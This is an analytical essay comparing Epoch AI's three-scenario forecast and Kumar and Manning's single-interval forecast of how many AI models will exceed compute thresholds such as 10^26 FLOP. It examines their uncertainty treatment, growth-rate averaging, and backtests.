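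In the median scenario, past trends continue until 2030. Investment in the largest training run grows about 3x a year, which Epoch AI considers sustainable because AI revenue has recently grown at a similar pace. The number of notable models grows 18% a year and the number near the frontier grows 11%, so compute becomes slightly less concentrated in the largest runs. From 2030, shortages of power and chips slow investment growth to 20% a year.

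The conservative scenario assumes disappointing AI progress over the next two years. Companies finish and use the clusters they are already building, which cost on the order of $10 billion, and investment then levels off. Epoch AI assumed a plateau rather than a decline because compute had grown for 15 years and companies had announced large building plans. Only one or two developers keep spending at this level, so the scenario has three models near the frontier, which is the historical median. The total number of notable models grows by only three or four a year.

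In the aggressive scenario, investors become convinced that AI will soon automate much of the economy and bring in trillions of dollars within a decade. Developers get around slow permitting and build faster than expected. Investment is also spread widely, so 18% of notable models are near the frontier, compared with about 7% in the median scenario.

Each outer scenario sets all three inputs to move the model counts in the same direction. Epoch AI acknowledges that low investment and high concentration need not go together, and says it combined them because they give the lowest plausible counts. Low investment may even reduce concentration. If the leader stops building larger clusters, rivals have time to come within a factor of ten of it, and the number of models near the frontier should rise. The outer scenarios are therefore better read as plausible extremes than as the most likely results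 of a bust or a boom.

### Trends, staff forecasts and a power check

Epoch AI started from historical trends, earlier work on the limits to scaling, and the infrastructure plans of the leading developers. On 24 March 2025 it also asked 13 of its staff to forecast investment in the largest training run in 2028 and the number of models near the frontier in 2027. Each gave a median and a 10th and 90th percentile. The chosen scenarios roughly match the staff averages, so they agree with the organisation's own judgment, but this is not an outside check.

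Epoch AI then checked how much power its draft scenarios would need. The investment input covers only the largest run, but the simulation implies many other runs that also need chips and electricity. In the median scenario, all models together use about five times the compute of the largest run. Epoch AI converted the total compute into chips and then into power, and found that the draft median and aggressive scenarios needed unreasonably large amounts of power in 2030. It lowered the median investment from about $300 billion to $200 billion and the aggressive figure from about $2 trillion to $1 trillion. The revised median scenario needs about 50 gigawatts for training in 2030, around half of what Epoch AI expected all AI data centres to have. The revised aggressive scenario needs about 700 gigawatts and $13 trillion of hardware, which Epoch AI calls plausible but unlikely.

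Because of the adjustment, the median scenario is not a pure extrapolation. If $3 billion grows 3x a year from the start of 2025, it passes $200 billion in late 2028 and reaches about $730 billion by the start of 2030. Reaching only $200 billion by then requires growth of about 2.3x a year. At that rate, with price-performance growing 1.3x a year and run duration 1.13x, compute would grow about 3.4x a year rather than the 4.6x that Epoch AI says the scenario sustains. These figures are rounded and the timing within 2030 is unclear, but the median scenario appears to include some of the slowdown that its description places after 2030.

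A lower median is sensible if there won't be enough power to sustain the trend. Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, also projects that the largest models of 2030 will need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment if current trends continue. Because Epoch AI produced both the forecast and the report, their agreement is not independent support.

### What the bands include

Epoch AI's forecast of price-performance starts from the H100. It allows a factor-of-two range in the chip's peak speed, because developers may train with 16-bit or faster 8-bit arithmetic, and assumes that training achieves 20% to 60% of the peak. In the forecast, chip performance then improves by 1.3x to 1.6x a year while the price of a chip rises by 1.0x to 1.2x a year. At the median, operations per dollar increase by about 1.3x a year.

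The largest training run lasts 100 days at the start of the forecast. At the 10th percentile, the duration stays at 100 days because competition pushes developers to release models often. At the median, it grows about 13% a year at first. At the 90th percentile, it grows 31% a year at first and levels off at about nine months, beyond which a developer would do better to wait for newer hardware.

The third source of uncertainty in the bands is the shape of the compute distribution. Epoch AI pooled the years from 2010 to 2024 because it found no clear trend in the shape, but individual years differ enough that using the distribution from 2010 instead of 2017 can change the forecast counts by up to a factor of two.

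Each scenario fixes the paths of investment, the total number of models, and the number of models near the frontier, so the bands do not include error in estimating those paths. A band shows how far the count could vary if all three turned out exactly as assumed.

### Results for different thresholds

In the median scenario, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP rises from 10 by 2026 to about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. For 2027, the conservative scenario gives about 10 models and the aggressive scenario about 80. Epoch AI says the differences between scenarios grow over time, which is true of the absolute numbers, but the ratio of the aggressive count to the conservative one rises only from 8 in 2027 to 8.7 in 2030.

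At a threshold of 10^28 FLOP, the scenarios differ mainly in when the first models appear, which is 2027 in the aggressive scenario, 2028 in the median one and 2029 in the conservative one. A regulator choosing a high threshold therefore needs to know more about future investment than one choosing a low threshold.

Epoch AI tested how much each input matters by moving it from its low value to its high value, holding the others constant, and recording the change in the number of models above 10^26 FLOP. The number of models near the frontier has a very large effect at first, because 10^26 FLOP is then near the frontier, but hardly any by 2030. The total number of models and the shape of the distribution have a more consistent effect. Investment has a smaller effect, and price-performance and duration have the smallest.

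Investment affects the number of models above 10^26 FLOP less than the total number of models does, because that threshold is far below the largest run. With the median inputs, the largest run of 2030 takes roughly 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 2,000 times the threshold. Halving investment moves the threshold from 0.05% to 0.1% of the largest run, which removes only the models between those two points. Halving the total number of models removes about half the count. At a threshold of 10^28 FLOP, halving investment moves the threshold from 5% to 10% of the largest run, close to the top of the distribution, where it can remove most of the models above the threshold.

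Epoch AI attributes the weak effect of price-performance and duration to their narrower ranges of uncertainty, which span a factor of 3 to 10, compared with about 300 for investment in 2030. But its investment scenarios for 2030 run from $30 billion to $1 trillion, a factor of about 33. The factor of 300 is close to the ratio of $1 trillion to the $3 billion starting point, so it may describe growth within the aggressive scenario rather than the spread between scenarios.

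The correction weakens the explanation more than the result. If price-performance spans a factor of 10 and duration a factor of 3, and the two vary independently, together they span a factor of about 13, which is not negligible next to 33. The sensitivity analysis measured the effect on counts directly, so its ranking of the inputs may still be right for 10^26 FLOP. Price-performance and duration deserve more attention than they get in the text for thresholds near the frontier, where the size of the largest run matters more.

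### Model-form error between the scenarios

Epoch AI's three scenarios for the total number of models are different fits to one dataset, the number of notable models with compute estimates since 2010. The conservative scenario fits a straight line and reaches 68 models in 2030. The median scenario fits an exponential curve and reaches 162. The aggressive scenario fits an exponential curve only to 2010–2021, when growth was 25% a year, and reaches 310. The differences between the scenarios come from the choice of curve and time window, so they are model-form error, even though Epoch AI presents them as different futures.

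The fits to past data are poor evidence for either a straight line or the exponential curve that Epoch AI used for its median path, because the result reverses when the starting year changes. For 2010–2024, the straight line has a BIC of 59 and the exponential curve has 71, which gives odds of about 400 to 1 for the line. When the data start in 2000, the exponential has 112 and the line has 124, which gives the same odds for the exponential. Epoch AI had fair reasons for choosing the exponential, since it fits the longer record better and the number of AI publications has also grown exponentially.

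The number of notable models with compute estimates has fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch AI thinks the fall is mostly due to a reporting lag. Models that qualify through citations enter the database late, and an older copy of the database showed a similar fall that began earlier. Developers have also published fewer details about their training runs. The aggressive path assumes that the lag explains the whole fall.

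More recent data don't settle the matter. The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual survey, counted 95 notable models from 2025 in Epoch AI's dataset, fewer than from 2024. But it used a copy from February 2026, too early for many 2025 models to have qualified as notable. The count also includes models without compute estimates, so it is not comparable with the forecast's input.

The median path also cannot continue indefinitely. Notable models with compute estimates are a subset of all notable models, whose number has grown by only 12% a year. If that growth continues, there will be 155 notable models in 2030, fewer than the 162 with compute estimates in the median scenario, so at least one of the trends has to change by then.

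By a rough calculation, about half of the scenario spread on a logarithmic scale comes from the choice of curve for the number of models. Releases from 2025 to 2029 total about 290 notable models on the conservative path, 510 on the median path and 830 on the aggressive path. If the same share of models exceeded 10^26 FLOP in every scenario, the aggressive count above that threshold would be 2.9 times the conservative one. The forecast ratio is 8.7 (528 to 61). Treating 61 and 528 as the effects of an investment bust and an investment boom would therefore overestimate how much depends on investment.

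### Scenario assumptions inside the bands

Whether the compute of models in 2030 will be spread out as it was in 2010 or as it was in 2017 is an assumption about the future structure of the industry. The band includes this assumption even though more precise data on past models would not settle it. The assumption has an effect of up to a factor of two, close to the factor of 2.2 between the median and aggressive counts.

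Epoch AI varied investment between scenarios, despite its smaller effect, because a dollar amount is easier to define and interpret than the shape of a distribution. The division between scenario spread and fit error therefore reflects convenience as much as the source of the uncertainty. The number of models near the frontier describes the top of the same distribution but varies between scenarios, so uncertainty about that distribution contributes to both scenario spread and fit error.

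The design also omits a link between investment and run duration. Epoch AI inferred the growth of investment from the growth of training compute, not from spending records. It divided the trends in price-performance and duration out of the 4.6x annual growth in compute, which left about 3x a year. A faster duration trend would have given slower investment growth. According to Epoch AI's 2025 analysis of training durations, longer runs account for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. At 4.6x a year, a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale is about 1.7x a year. Dividing out that trend along with price-performance leaves about 2.1x a year for investment.

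This is close to a direct estimate for a similar period in Epoch AI's newsletter, which reported that the hardware costs of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every year since 2019. Over five years, growth of 3x a year multiplies to about six times as much as growth of 2.1x a year, which is nearly the gap between the conservative and median investment paths. The comparison is imperfect because the periods don't match exactly and the largest run may not use all of the largest supercomputer. Still, some of the apparent uncertainty about future investment is uncertainty about what drove compute growth in the past.

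Epoch AI says it left out interactions between investment and the other inputs. High investment might pay for better hardware, which would raise compute further. Faster hardware improvement might also shorten training runs, because older chips would lose their value sooner, and this would offset some of the gain. In the conservative scenario, developers with flat budgets might train for longer. The forecast uses the same range of price-performance and duration in all three scenarios, so the bands leave out these effects. Their direction isn't obvious, but the error is probably small for the 2030 count of models above 10^26 FLOP, because price-performance and duration have little effect on that count.

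Undercounting is a larger source of uncertainty, and neither the scenarios nor the bands include it. In 2025 at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had compute estimates. Epoch AI warns that its counts could be four or more times too low for thresholds two to three orders of magnitude below the frontier. In the median scenario, 10^26 FLOP would be that far below the frontier by 2030. If the 2025 ratio held, the 235 notable models above that threshold would correspond to about 900 models in all. A law that applies to every model above a threshold would therefore cover many more models than the headline figure in any scenario.

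### Combining the scenarios

Combining the bands from different scenarios into a single interval requires a probability for each scenario. The range from the bottom of the conservative band to the top of the aggressive one is not an 80% interval, and the forecast does not give its probability. The median band alone does not represent the whole forecast either. If the median scenario has a probability of 50%, its 80% band contributes only 40 percentage points of coverage, plus the probability that another scenario occurs and its outcome falls inside the band.

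The between-scenario term in the law of total variance shows how much the weights matter. Counts differ by ratios, so the calculation uses logarithms. The base-10 logarithms of 61, 235 and 528 are 1.79, 2.37 and 2.72. With weights of 25%, 50% and 25%, their mean is

0.25 × 1.79 + 0.50 × 2.37 + 0.25 × 2.72 = 2.31.

The weighted average of the squared distances from that mean is 0.113. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.34 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 2.2. With weights of 10%, 80% and 10%, the standard deviation falls to 0.21, a factor of about 1.6. The table adds three more sets of weights. All the weights are illustrative and do not come from Epoch AI.

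| Weights (conservative / median / aggressive) | Central count (geometric mean) | Standard deviation between scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 80 / 10 | 223 | Factor of 1.6 |
| 25 / 50 / 25 | 205 | Factor of 2.2 |
| Equal thirds | 196 | Factor of 2.4 |
| 40 / 50 / 10 | 149 | Factor of 2.1 |
| 10 / 50 / 40 | 284 | Factor of 1.9 |

Symmetric weights change the spread but keep the central count close to 200. Unequal weights also move the central count. With the same three forecasts, a reader who thinks a stall is four times as likely as a boom gets a central count about half that of a reader who thinks a boom is four times as likely as a stall.

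Uncertainty inside the bands adds to this. Suppose, as a rough guess, that the factor of two from the compute distribution spans the middle 80% of outcomes within a scenario, and that the other inputs add little. The standard deviation within each scenario is then about 0.12 orders of magnitude. With weights of 25/50/25, the total standard deviation is a factor of 2.3, and differences between scenarios account for 89% of the total variance. With weights of 10/80/10, the total is a factor of 1.8, and the share is 77%. Scenario spread is therefore probably the larger part for any weights that give a bust or a boom a meaningful probability, though much of it is the model-form error in the number of models.

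The staff forecasts offer a partial basis for weights because they included 10th and 90th percentiles. Epoch AI set the aggressive scenario's number of near-frontier models to agree with a July 2024 staff forecast, whose average 90th percentile was 25 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026. If the final count were lognormally distributed, with 61 and 528 as its 10th and 90th percentiles, its geometric standard deviation would be about 2.3.

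Percentiles for single inputs don't apply to a scenario that combines three of them. If each input had a 25% chance of following its low path, and the inputs were independent, the chance of all three doing so would be less than 2%. The inputs are probably correlated, so the true figure could be much higher, but it would still be below 25% unless they always followed their low paths together. Weights of 25/50/25 may therefore exaggerate the spread.

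Newer evidence could also change the weights, mainly for investment. The New Carlisle data centre in Indiana, where the AI developer Anthropic uses Amazon's chips, had a capital cost of about $39 billion in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. It should reach about $73 billion in early 2028. If hardware makes up two thirds of the total, a share assumed here only for illustration, hardware cost will rise from about $26 billion to $49 billion. The $49 billion is well above the conservative plateau of $30 billion but below the $81 billion that growth of 3x a year from 2025 would give by the start of 2028.

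This counts against the conservative investment path, but not decisively. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) cautions that a whole data centre may not be used for a single training run, and a company can build a large site mainly to serve its users. Total spending on compute has also grown, by 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, but those figures cover every use of compute.

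Even strong evidence against a plateau in investment would not justify an equal cut in the conservative scenario's weight, because the number of notable models could still grow linearly, and that input has a larger effect on the count at 10^26 FLOP. Three paths for each of three inputs make 27 combinations, and the published scenarios cover three of them. Counts for the others, such as high investment with slow growth in the number of models, would let a reader weight each input separately. A regulator needs weights to decide how many staff to hire, but not to know whether a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP will soon cover dozens of models, because even the conservative scenario gives 61.

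## Kumar and Manning's 2025 forecast with a single interval

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), published a month before Epoch AI's three scenarios, forecast similar counts and gave one interval for each. By the end of 2028, Kumar and Manning expect 165 foundation models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306, and 81 trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, with an interval of 45 to 148. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. The 10^26 threshold comes from the US AI Diffusion Framework as it stood when they wrote.

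A regulator can plan around a range like this without first choosing a scenario. But Kumar and Manning got their single growth rate for AI compute by averaging two sources that disagreed strongly, so their interval leaves out most of that disagreement.

### From total compute to a count

The forecast starts with all the compute used for AI in a year and divides it up:

1. Project total AI compute to 2028 from an assumed growth rate.
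2. Take the share that goes to training, as opposed to running models for users and other work.
3. Allocate the training compute across model sizes by a rule fitted to past data.
4. Sample the share of training compute that the largest model takes, which sets the size of that model and so of all the others.
5. Count the models above each threshold.

Repeating the sampling many times gives a distribution of counts, and the interval is the middle 90% of that distribution. Epoch AI's forecast takes the number of models released each year as an input, but here it is a result that depends on how much compute there is to divide and how the rule divides it.

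The rule is

A(m) = m^k,

where m is a model's compute as a fraction of the largest run, and A(m) is the share of training compute that goes to models of that size or smaller. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line, and k is its slope, or allocation gradient. With k = 1, models below a tenth of the largest run get 10% of the compute. With k = 0.6 they get 25%, so more of the money goes to small models.

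The rule also determines how many models there are. The compute that goes to sizes close to m is proportional to km^(k−1), and each model of that size uses m times as much as the largest run. Dividing one by the other and adding up the sizes from some fraction m₀ to 1 gives

N = (k/s) × (m₀^(k−1) − 1)/(1 − k),

where s is the largest run's share of training compute. When k = 1, this becomes ln(1/m₀)/s. The table applies the formula to one year's models with s set to 15%.

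| Models within this factor of the largest run | k = 1 | k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 100 | 31 | 53 |
| 1,000 | 46 | 148 |

Kumar and Manning also forecast the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, and the first row explains why the median stays at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. Total compute doesn't appear in the formula, so faster growth increases the compute of every model without changing how many are near the top. The gradient hardly matters either, so the count depends mainly on s, and a value of about 15% reproduces their median. That is close to the 20% implied by Epoch AI's median scenario, in which all models together use five times the compute of the largest run.

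A fixed threshold falls further behind the largest run each year. With k = 1 and steady growth, the number of models added each year rises by a constant amount, so the total grows roughly with the square of time. This fits the workshop version of the paper, where Kumar and Manning call the growth superlinear but subexponential. A threshold defined relative to the frontier is therefore much easier to forecast than a fixed one, but a regulator must know the size of the largest run to apply it.

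### Two growth rates made into one

The historical trend gave Kumar and Manning growth of 6.3x a year in total compute. For the other rate, 3.4x, they used Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, which is a scenario of very rapid AI progress. They gave the historical rate a weight of 25% and the forecast a weight of 75%:

0.25 × 6.3 + 0.75 × 3.4 ≈ 4.1.

Kumar and Manning then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The choice between these rates has a large effect because growth compounds. From the end of 2024 to the end of 2028, compute grows about 130x at the lower rate, 290x at the average and 1,600x at the historical rate.

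The noise covers little of that range. The historical rate is 2.2 above the average, which is more than four standard deviations. If the noise is normally distributed, a draw that high occurs about once in 150,000 rounds, although Kumar and Manning gave the rate a weight of one in four. Only about 7% of draws are at or below 3.4x, even though that rate carries most of the weight.

A mixture would treat the weights as probabilities. Each round would use 6.3x with a probability of 25% and 3.4x with a probability of 75%. The average is the same, but the standard deviation of the two rates alone is

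√(0.25 × 0.75) × (6.3 − 3.4) ≈ 1.26.

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of research on combining forecasts, shows that the law of total variance also applies here, with sources in place of scenarios. If each rate also has its own noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the total standard deviation is 1.35, and differences between the sources' rates account for 86% of the variance.

The next table compares the two methods, assuming that each round draws one growth rate and keeps it for all four years.

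| | Averaged rate | Mixture of rates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean annual growth | 4.1x | 4.1x |
| Standard deviation of annual growth | 0.5 | 1.35 |
| Chance of growth of 6.3x or more | About 1 in 150,000 | About 1 in 8 |
| Median growth over four years | 290x | 170x |
| 90% range of growth over four years | 120x–600x | 50x–2,000x |

The mixture's median is lower because most of its rounds use the lower rate. Averaging puts the centre of the forecast at 4.1x, between the two sources, where the mixture has few rounds.

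### When averaging is reasonable

One argument for averaging is that a mixture of well-calibrated forecasts can be underconfident, with a range wider than the evidence supports, according to *Forecast combinations*. An alternative to mixing is to average the forecasts' quantiles, taking the weighted mean of their medians, of their 5th percentiles and so on. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) derives conditions under which this gives a narrower forecast than mixing without making it overconfident. For two normal distributions, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging quantiles gives the distribution Kumar and Manning used, centred on 4.1x with a standard deviation of 0.5.

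Kumar and Manning's method has some support if 6.3x and 3.4x are two noisy estimates of the same thing, each accurate to within about 0.5. Then part of the noise cancels, and the true value is probably somewhere in between. But estimates that accurate should rarely differ by 2.9. Either at least one of them is much less certain, or they describe different futures, and in both cases a standard deviation of 0.5 is too small. The same review reports that mixing forecasts tends to improve calibration when the separate forecasts are overconfident.

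The different-futures reading seems closer to the truth here. The historical rate applies only if the conditions behind past growth last. Dean builds his forecast from the supply chain, and expects advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, both needed to make AI chips, to limit growth in chip production to about 1.65x a year. Those limits could bind fully, partly or not at all, and a reader would want a probability for each. A standard deviation of 0.5 is about right for the fit error of a single trend. Epoch AI's 90% interval of 4x to 6x for frontier language models, for example, corresponds to about 0.6. A standard deviation of 0.5 therefore leaves almost no room for the difference between the sources.

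### One draw or four

Kumar and Manning don't specify whether the noise is drawn once per simulation round or separately for each year. With a single draw, a growth rate that is too high stays too high for all four years, and the 90% range of total growth is 120x to 600x. With a new draw each year, high and low years partly cancel, and the range narrows to about 190x to 420x. The standard deviation falls by about half, from 0.21 to 0.11 orders of magnitude.

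A single draw is like the error in a random walk's drift, while yearly draws are like its shocks, and a full forecast would include both. If the draws are yearly, the forecast has no real uncertainty about the long-run rate, and an average of 6.3x over four years would be almost nine standard deviations from the mean.

### What the 3.4x measures

Another problem with the lower rate, 3.4x a year, is that Kumar and Manning treat it as growth in total AI compute, but in Dean's forecast it is growth in the leading AI company's compute. Dean expects the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25x a year and the leading company's share of it to grow 1.5x a year, which multiply to 3.4x. If Kumar and Manning had used 2.25x instead, their weighted average would be about 3.3x, and compute would grow about 110x over four years instead of 290x.

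Dean's forecast also ends in December 2027. He expects limits on silicon wafer production to slow the growth of chip output after that, from 1.65x to around 1.25x a year. Extending 3.4x through 2028 leaves out this slowdown.

Later evidence supports the 4.1x rate better than this mismatch would suggest. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the global stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and will grow at a similar rate in 2026, while OpenAI's compute grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025. Global growth of 3x is well above Dean's 2.25x, but more than two standard deviations below the average that Kumar and Manning used for total compute. A rate of 4.1x looks about right for OpenAI. These estimates are tentative, and two years of data don't establish a trend.

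Kumar and Manning also take the share of compute that goes to training from Dean. It falls from 40% to 20% over the forecast, which reduces the growth of training compute over four years from 290x to about 145x. Dean describes this part of his work as exploratory, a best guess that depends far more on the events of *AI 2027* than his chip forecast does. In that scenario, the leading company moves compute from training runs to experiments and automated research because AI systems have begun to do the research themselves. Kumar and Manning's counts therefore depend on part of this scenario, and their interval does not show that dependence.

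The share may not transfer, because it describes one leading company, and Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together had less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. The fall also depends on whether generating synthetic data counts as training, the same accounting question that arose with AlphaGo Zero's simulated games. Dean lists this generation separately, at 20% of the company's compute in 2024 and 22% in late 2027. Adding it to the training runs gives a fall from 60% to 42%, which is much less than a halving.

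### The scenarios in the appendices

Kumar and Manning reran the forecast with other assumptions, and the results are in effect scenarios that the main interval leaves out. The results for models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 show how much the choice of inputs affects the forecast.

| Assumption | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main forecast | 165 | 103–306 |
| Equal weights on the two growth rates | 195 | 115–363 |
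| Allocation gradient of 0.5–0.7 | 359 | 205–637 |

Equal weights raise the growth rate to 4.85x, which nearly doubles total growth over four years, from 290x to about 550x, but the median count rises by only 18%. If the count responded in the same proportion over the whole range of growth rates, 3.4x alone would give a median of about 135 models and 6.3x alone about 255, both inside the main interval. This extrapolates far from one result, but it suggests that averaging the rates had a limited effect on the forecast at this threshold. On the same assumption, a mixture would widen the 90% interval from a factor of three to a factor of about four.

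The gradient matters much more. With a range of 0.5 to 0.7, more compute goes to small models, and by 2028 a model just above 10^25 FLOP is small compared with the largest. The median rises to 359, above the main interval's upper end of 306, and the low end of the new interval, 205, is above the main forecast's median. A reader who took 103 to 306 as the full range of uncertainty would consider 359 very unlikely, although changing one assumption makes it the central forecast.

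How much this should widen the interval depends on how likely the lower gradient is. The two medians are 0.34 orders of magnitude apart, and the standard deviation within the main forecast is about 0.14 if the counts are roughly lognormal. If the lower gradient has a 20% probability, a figure chosen only for illustration, the variance between the two cases is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.34², or 0.018. The variance within the main forecast is 0.021, so including the lower gradient would nearly double the total.

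Like the shape of Epoch AI's compute distribution, the gradient is partly an assumption about the industry's future, such as whether many companies will keep training their own mid-sized models. Epoch AI divided this uncertainty between its scenarios and its bands, while Kumar and Manning put it in an appendix. They also ran the model over past years. This can test the rule on the industry as it was, which helps somewhat in estimating the gradient but not much in predicting how it might change.

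Two tables in the appendices of Kumar and Manning's paper contain identical numbers for different assumptions. At least one is presumably a copying error, and neither is reliable. In January 2026 the paper's online record still listed only the original version.

Kumar and Manning defend the interval by explaining that it covers uncertainty in the parameters of their forecasting model, not in how AI models are selected into the dataset. This limit is fair, and Epoch AI's forecast has the same one. But the growth rate and the gradient are both parameters, and the interval covers only part of the uncertainty in either. Their defence explains why the interval leaves out uncertainty from missing models, but not why a growth rate with a weight of 25% almost never occurs in the simulation.

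### The two forecasts at the same dates

Both forecasts count models above 10^26 FLOP, so their ranges can be compared. Epoch AI's figures are for the start of each year, so they correspond to Kumar and Manning's figures for the end of the previous year. Epoch AI's values for the end of 2028 are interpolated here, assuming a constant growth rate between its published counts.

| Date | Kumar and Manning, 90% interval | Epoch AI, conservative | Epoch AI, median | Epoch AI, aggressive |
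|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 12–38 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| End of 2028 | 45–148 | About 33 | About 140 | About 280 |

At both dates, Epoch AI's low scenario is below Kumar and Manning's interval and its high scenario is above it. The two medians are closer, although Epoch AI's is in the upper part of the interval each time and close to the top by 2028. It reaches 80 models by the start of 2028, a year before Kumar and Manning's median reaches 81. Small differences mean little, since one forecast covers foundation models and the other covers notable models from a new training run.

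The two forecasts differ widely at the upper end for 2026. If Kumar and Manning's distribution is roughly lognormal, their interval of 12 to 38 implies a chance of around 1 in 10,000 that the count will reach 80, which Epoch AI considers a plausible extreme. A count of 10 is much less of a problem, since the same distribution implies a 1% to 2% chance of a result that low or lower. Averaging the two forecasts would not resolve the disagreement about the upper end, because only Epoch AI's treats an investment boom with many competing developers as a real possibility in 2025.

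Kumar and Manning's 90% interval is useful for planning and can be checked against later counts. An official deciding how many staff to hire can see that the forecast puts the chance of more than 148 models by the end of 2028 at about 5%, and can weigh that against the harm of being short-staffed. A count of 50 at the end of 2026 would fall outside the interval, but it would fall between two of Epoch AI's scenarios and so wouldn't show whether Epoch AI's forecast was wrong. One miss is weak evidence, since a good 90% interval misses one time in ten, but forecasts with probabilities can be scored over many tries, and forecasts without them can't.

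Readers can't easily change the assumptions behind the single interval. If investment collapses in 2027, someone using Epoch AI's forecast can turn to the conservative scenario or give it more weight, but someone using the single interval has to work out how the collapse would alter a growth rate that averages two sources, one of them mislabelled. Readers also can't tell from the published interval how much of its width comes from growth, the training share or the largest model's share.

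Kumar and Manning were better placed than Epoch AI to offer both formats, because they had already chosen weights. If they had published separate counts at 3.4x and 6.3x along with a mixture weighted 25% and 75%, readers could have used the combined interval or, if they didn't trust the weights, substituted their own.

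## Tests of the two forecasts against actual counts

Epoch AI and Kumar and Manning both checked their methods against past years, and both took the results as support for their forecasts. The checks give some reason to trust a compute trend over two or three years. They are much weaker evidence about 2028 or 2030, because investment grew throughout the years they cover and neither check used exactly the method behind the published forecast. The partial counts now available for 2025 fit Kumar and Manning's forecast fairly well at 10^25 FLOP, but at 10^26 FLOP the number of known models is well below the medians of both forecasts.

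### Epoch AI's backtest

Epoch AI fitted the average trend in training compute to data through 2022, extended it, and compared the predicted number of new models in 2024 with the actual number. It then repeated the test with data through 2019. Averaged over the four highest compute thresholds, the two-year forecast missed by 5 models and the five-year forecast by 8.5. Epoch AI was not surprised by the larger miss, since the 2019 data predate GPT-3, and concluded that its forecast to 2030 is roughly right.

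Whether a miss of 5 is large depends on the count. Kumar and Manning's data has 25 new models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023, 11 above 10^24 and 4 above 10^25. A miss of 5 would be a fifth of the first count and larger than the last. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has about 14 that were released in 2024 and have a numerical compute estimate. A miss of 5 is about a third of that count, and a miss of 8.5 is about 60%. The averages also don't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low, which a regulator planning staff numbers would want to know.

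The backtest used a simpler method than the forecast. It extrapolated compute directly instead of deriving it from investment and other inputs, so it provides no evidence about those inputs. It also used one compute path instead of three scenarios. Epoch AI reported the size of the errors but not how often the outcome fell inside an 80% band.

A miss from such a test combines fit error with the effect of any change in conditions, because the extrapolation doesn't account for what investors did after the cutoff. Investors kept spending more between 2019 and 2024, so conditions mostly favoured the trend. Even so, the five-year miss of 8.5 models looks large beside Epoch AI's bands. Predicting either 5.5 or 22.5 models when 14 appear is an error of 0.41 or 0.21 orders of magnitude, compared with a rough standard deviation of 0.12 within a scenario. The comparison is loose, since 8.5 is an average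 over several thresholds and the bands leave out uncertainty in the number of models. But it suggests that the median band isn't a reliable estimate of the median forecast's likely error.

The test was also easier than real forecasting because Epoch AI used its current dataset, cut off at 2019, which nobody had in 2019. A forecaster at the time had OpenAI's analysis of about 15 systems, with its doubling time of 3.4 months, and would have done far worse. A stricter backtest would use only the records and estimates that existed at the cutoff.

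Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of their fit because the records for that year looked incomplete, especially for smaller models, but Epoch AI used the same year as its test. The counts will rise as researchers add missing models, which will reduce the error of a forecast that was too high and increase the error of one that was too low.

### Kumar and Manning's retrodiction

Kumar and Manning ran their model over 2020 to 2023 and compared its 90% intervals with 24 observed counts. Twelve are cumulative counts of models above a fixed threshold, and twelve are counts of each year's new models within a given distance of the largest run. Each cell in the table gives the observed count, followed in brackets by the predicted 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile.

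| Year | Above 10^23 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP | Within 0.5 orders of magnitude | Within 1 order of magnitude | Within 1.5 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 (0, 1, 4) | 0 (0, 0, 0) | 0 (0, 0, 0) | 3 (1, 6, 12) | 7 (5, 12, 24) | 11 (8, 18, 39) |
| 2021 | 9 (8, 13, 27) | 3 (0, 2, 3) | 0 (0, 0, 0) | 4 (1, 4, 19) | 19 (5, 9, 34) | 27 (8, 15, 51) |
| 2022 | 29 (19, 29, 60) | 8 (3, 8, 10) | 0 (0, 0, 0) | 5 (1, 5, 12) | 16 (4, 9, 28) | 22 (7, 15, 44) |
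| 2023 | 54 (36, 54, 128) | 19 (13, 22, 44) | 4 (0, 4, 5) | 5 (2, 4, 18) | 11 (5, 9, 35) | 17 (9, 14, 50) |

All 24 observed counts fall inside their intervals. Kumar and Manning call this considerable evidence that their intervals for future years will capture the true counts, but the evidence is weaker than it looks.

In four of the cells, the model predicted exactly zero and the actual count was zero. At least two of these zeros, both for 2020, were close to certain. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which was about 46% of all the training compute in the data for 2020. All of that year's models together therefore used roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP, so none could have reached 10^24. Any method that started from about the right total would have predicted both 2020 zeros correctly.

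The other 20 cells are far from independent. A model above 10^24 FLOP is also above 10^23, and the cumulative count for 2023 includes the count for 2022. Errors within a year also tend to go in the same direction. In 2020, all three counts relative to the largest run were below the forecasting model's median. An unusually dominant AI model like GPT-3 lowers all three. From 2021 to 2023, none of the nine counts was below the median, and in 2021 the count within one order of magnitude of the largest run was about twice the median.

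If all 20 cells were independent, hitting every one would show with 95% confidence that the intervals' true coverage is at least 86%. If only the four years are independent, that lower bound falls to 47%. The real situation is somewhere between these cases, probably nearer the second, so the test could fail to detect 90% intervals that contain the actual count only half the time.

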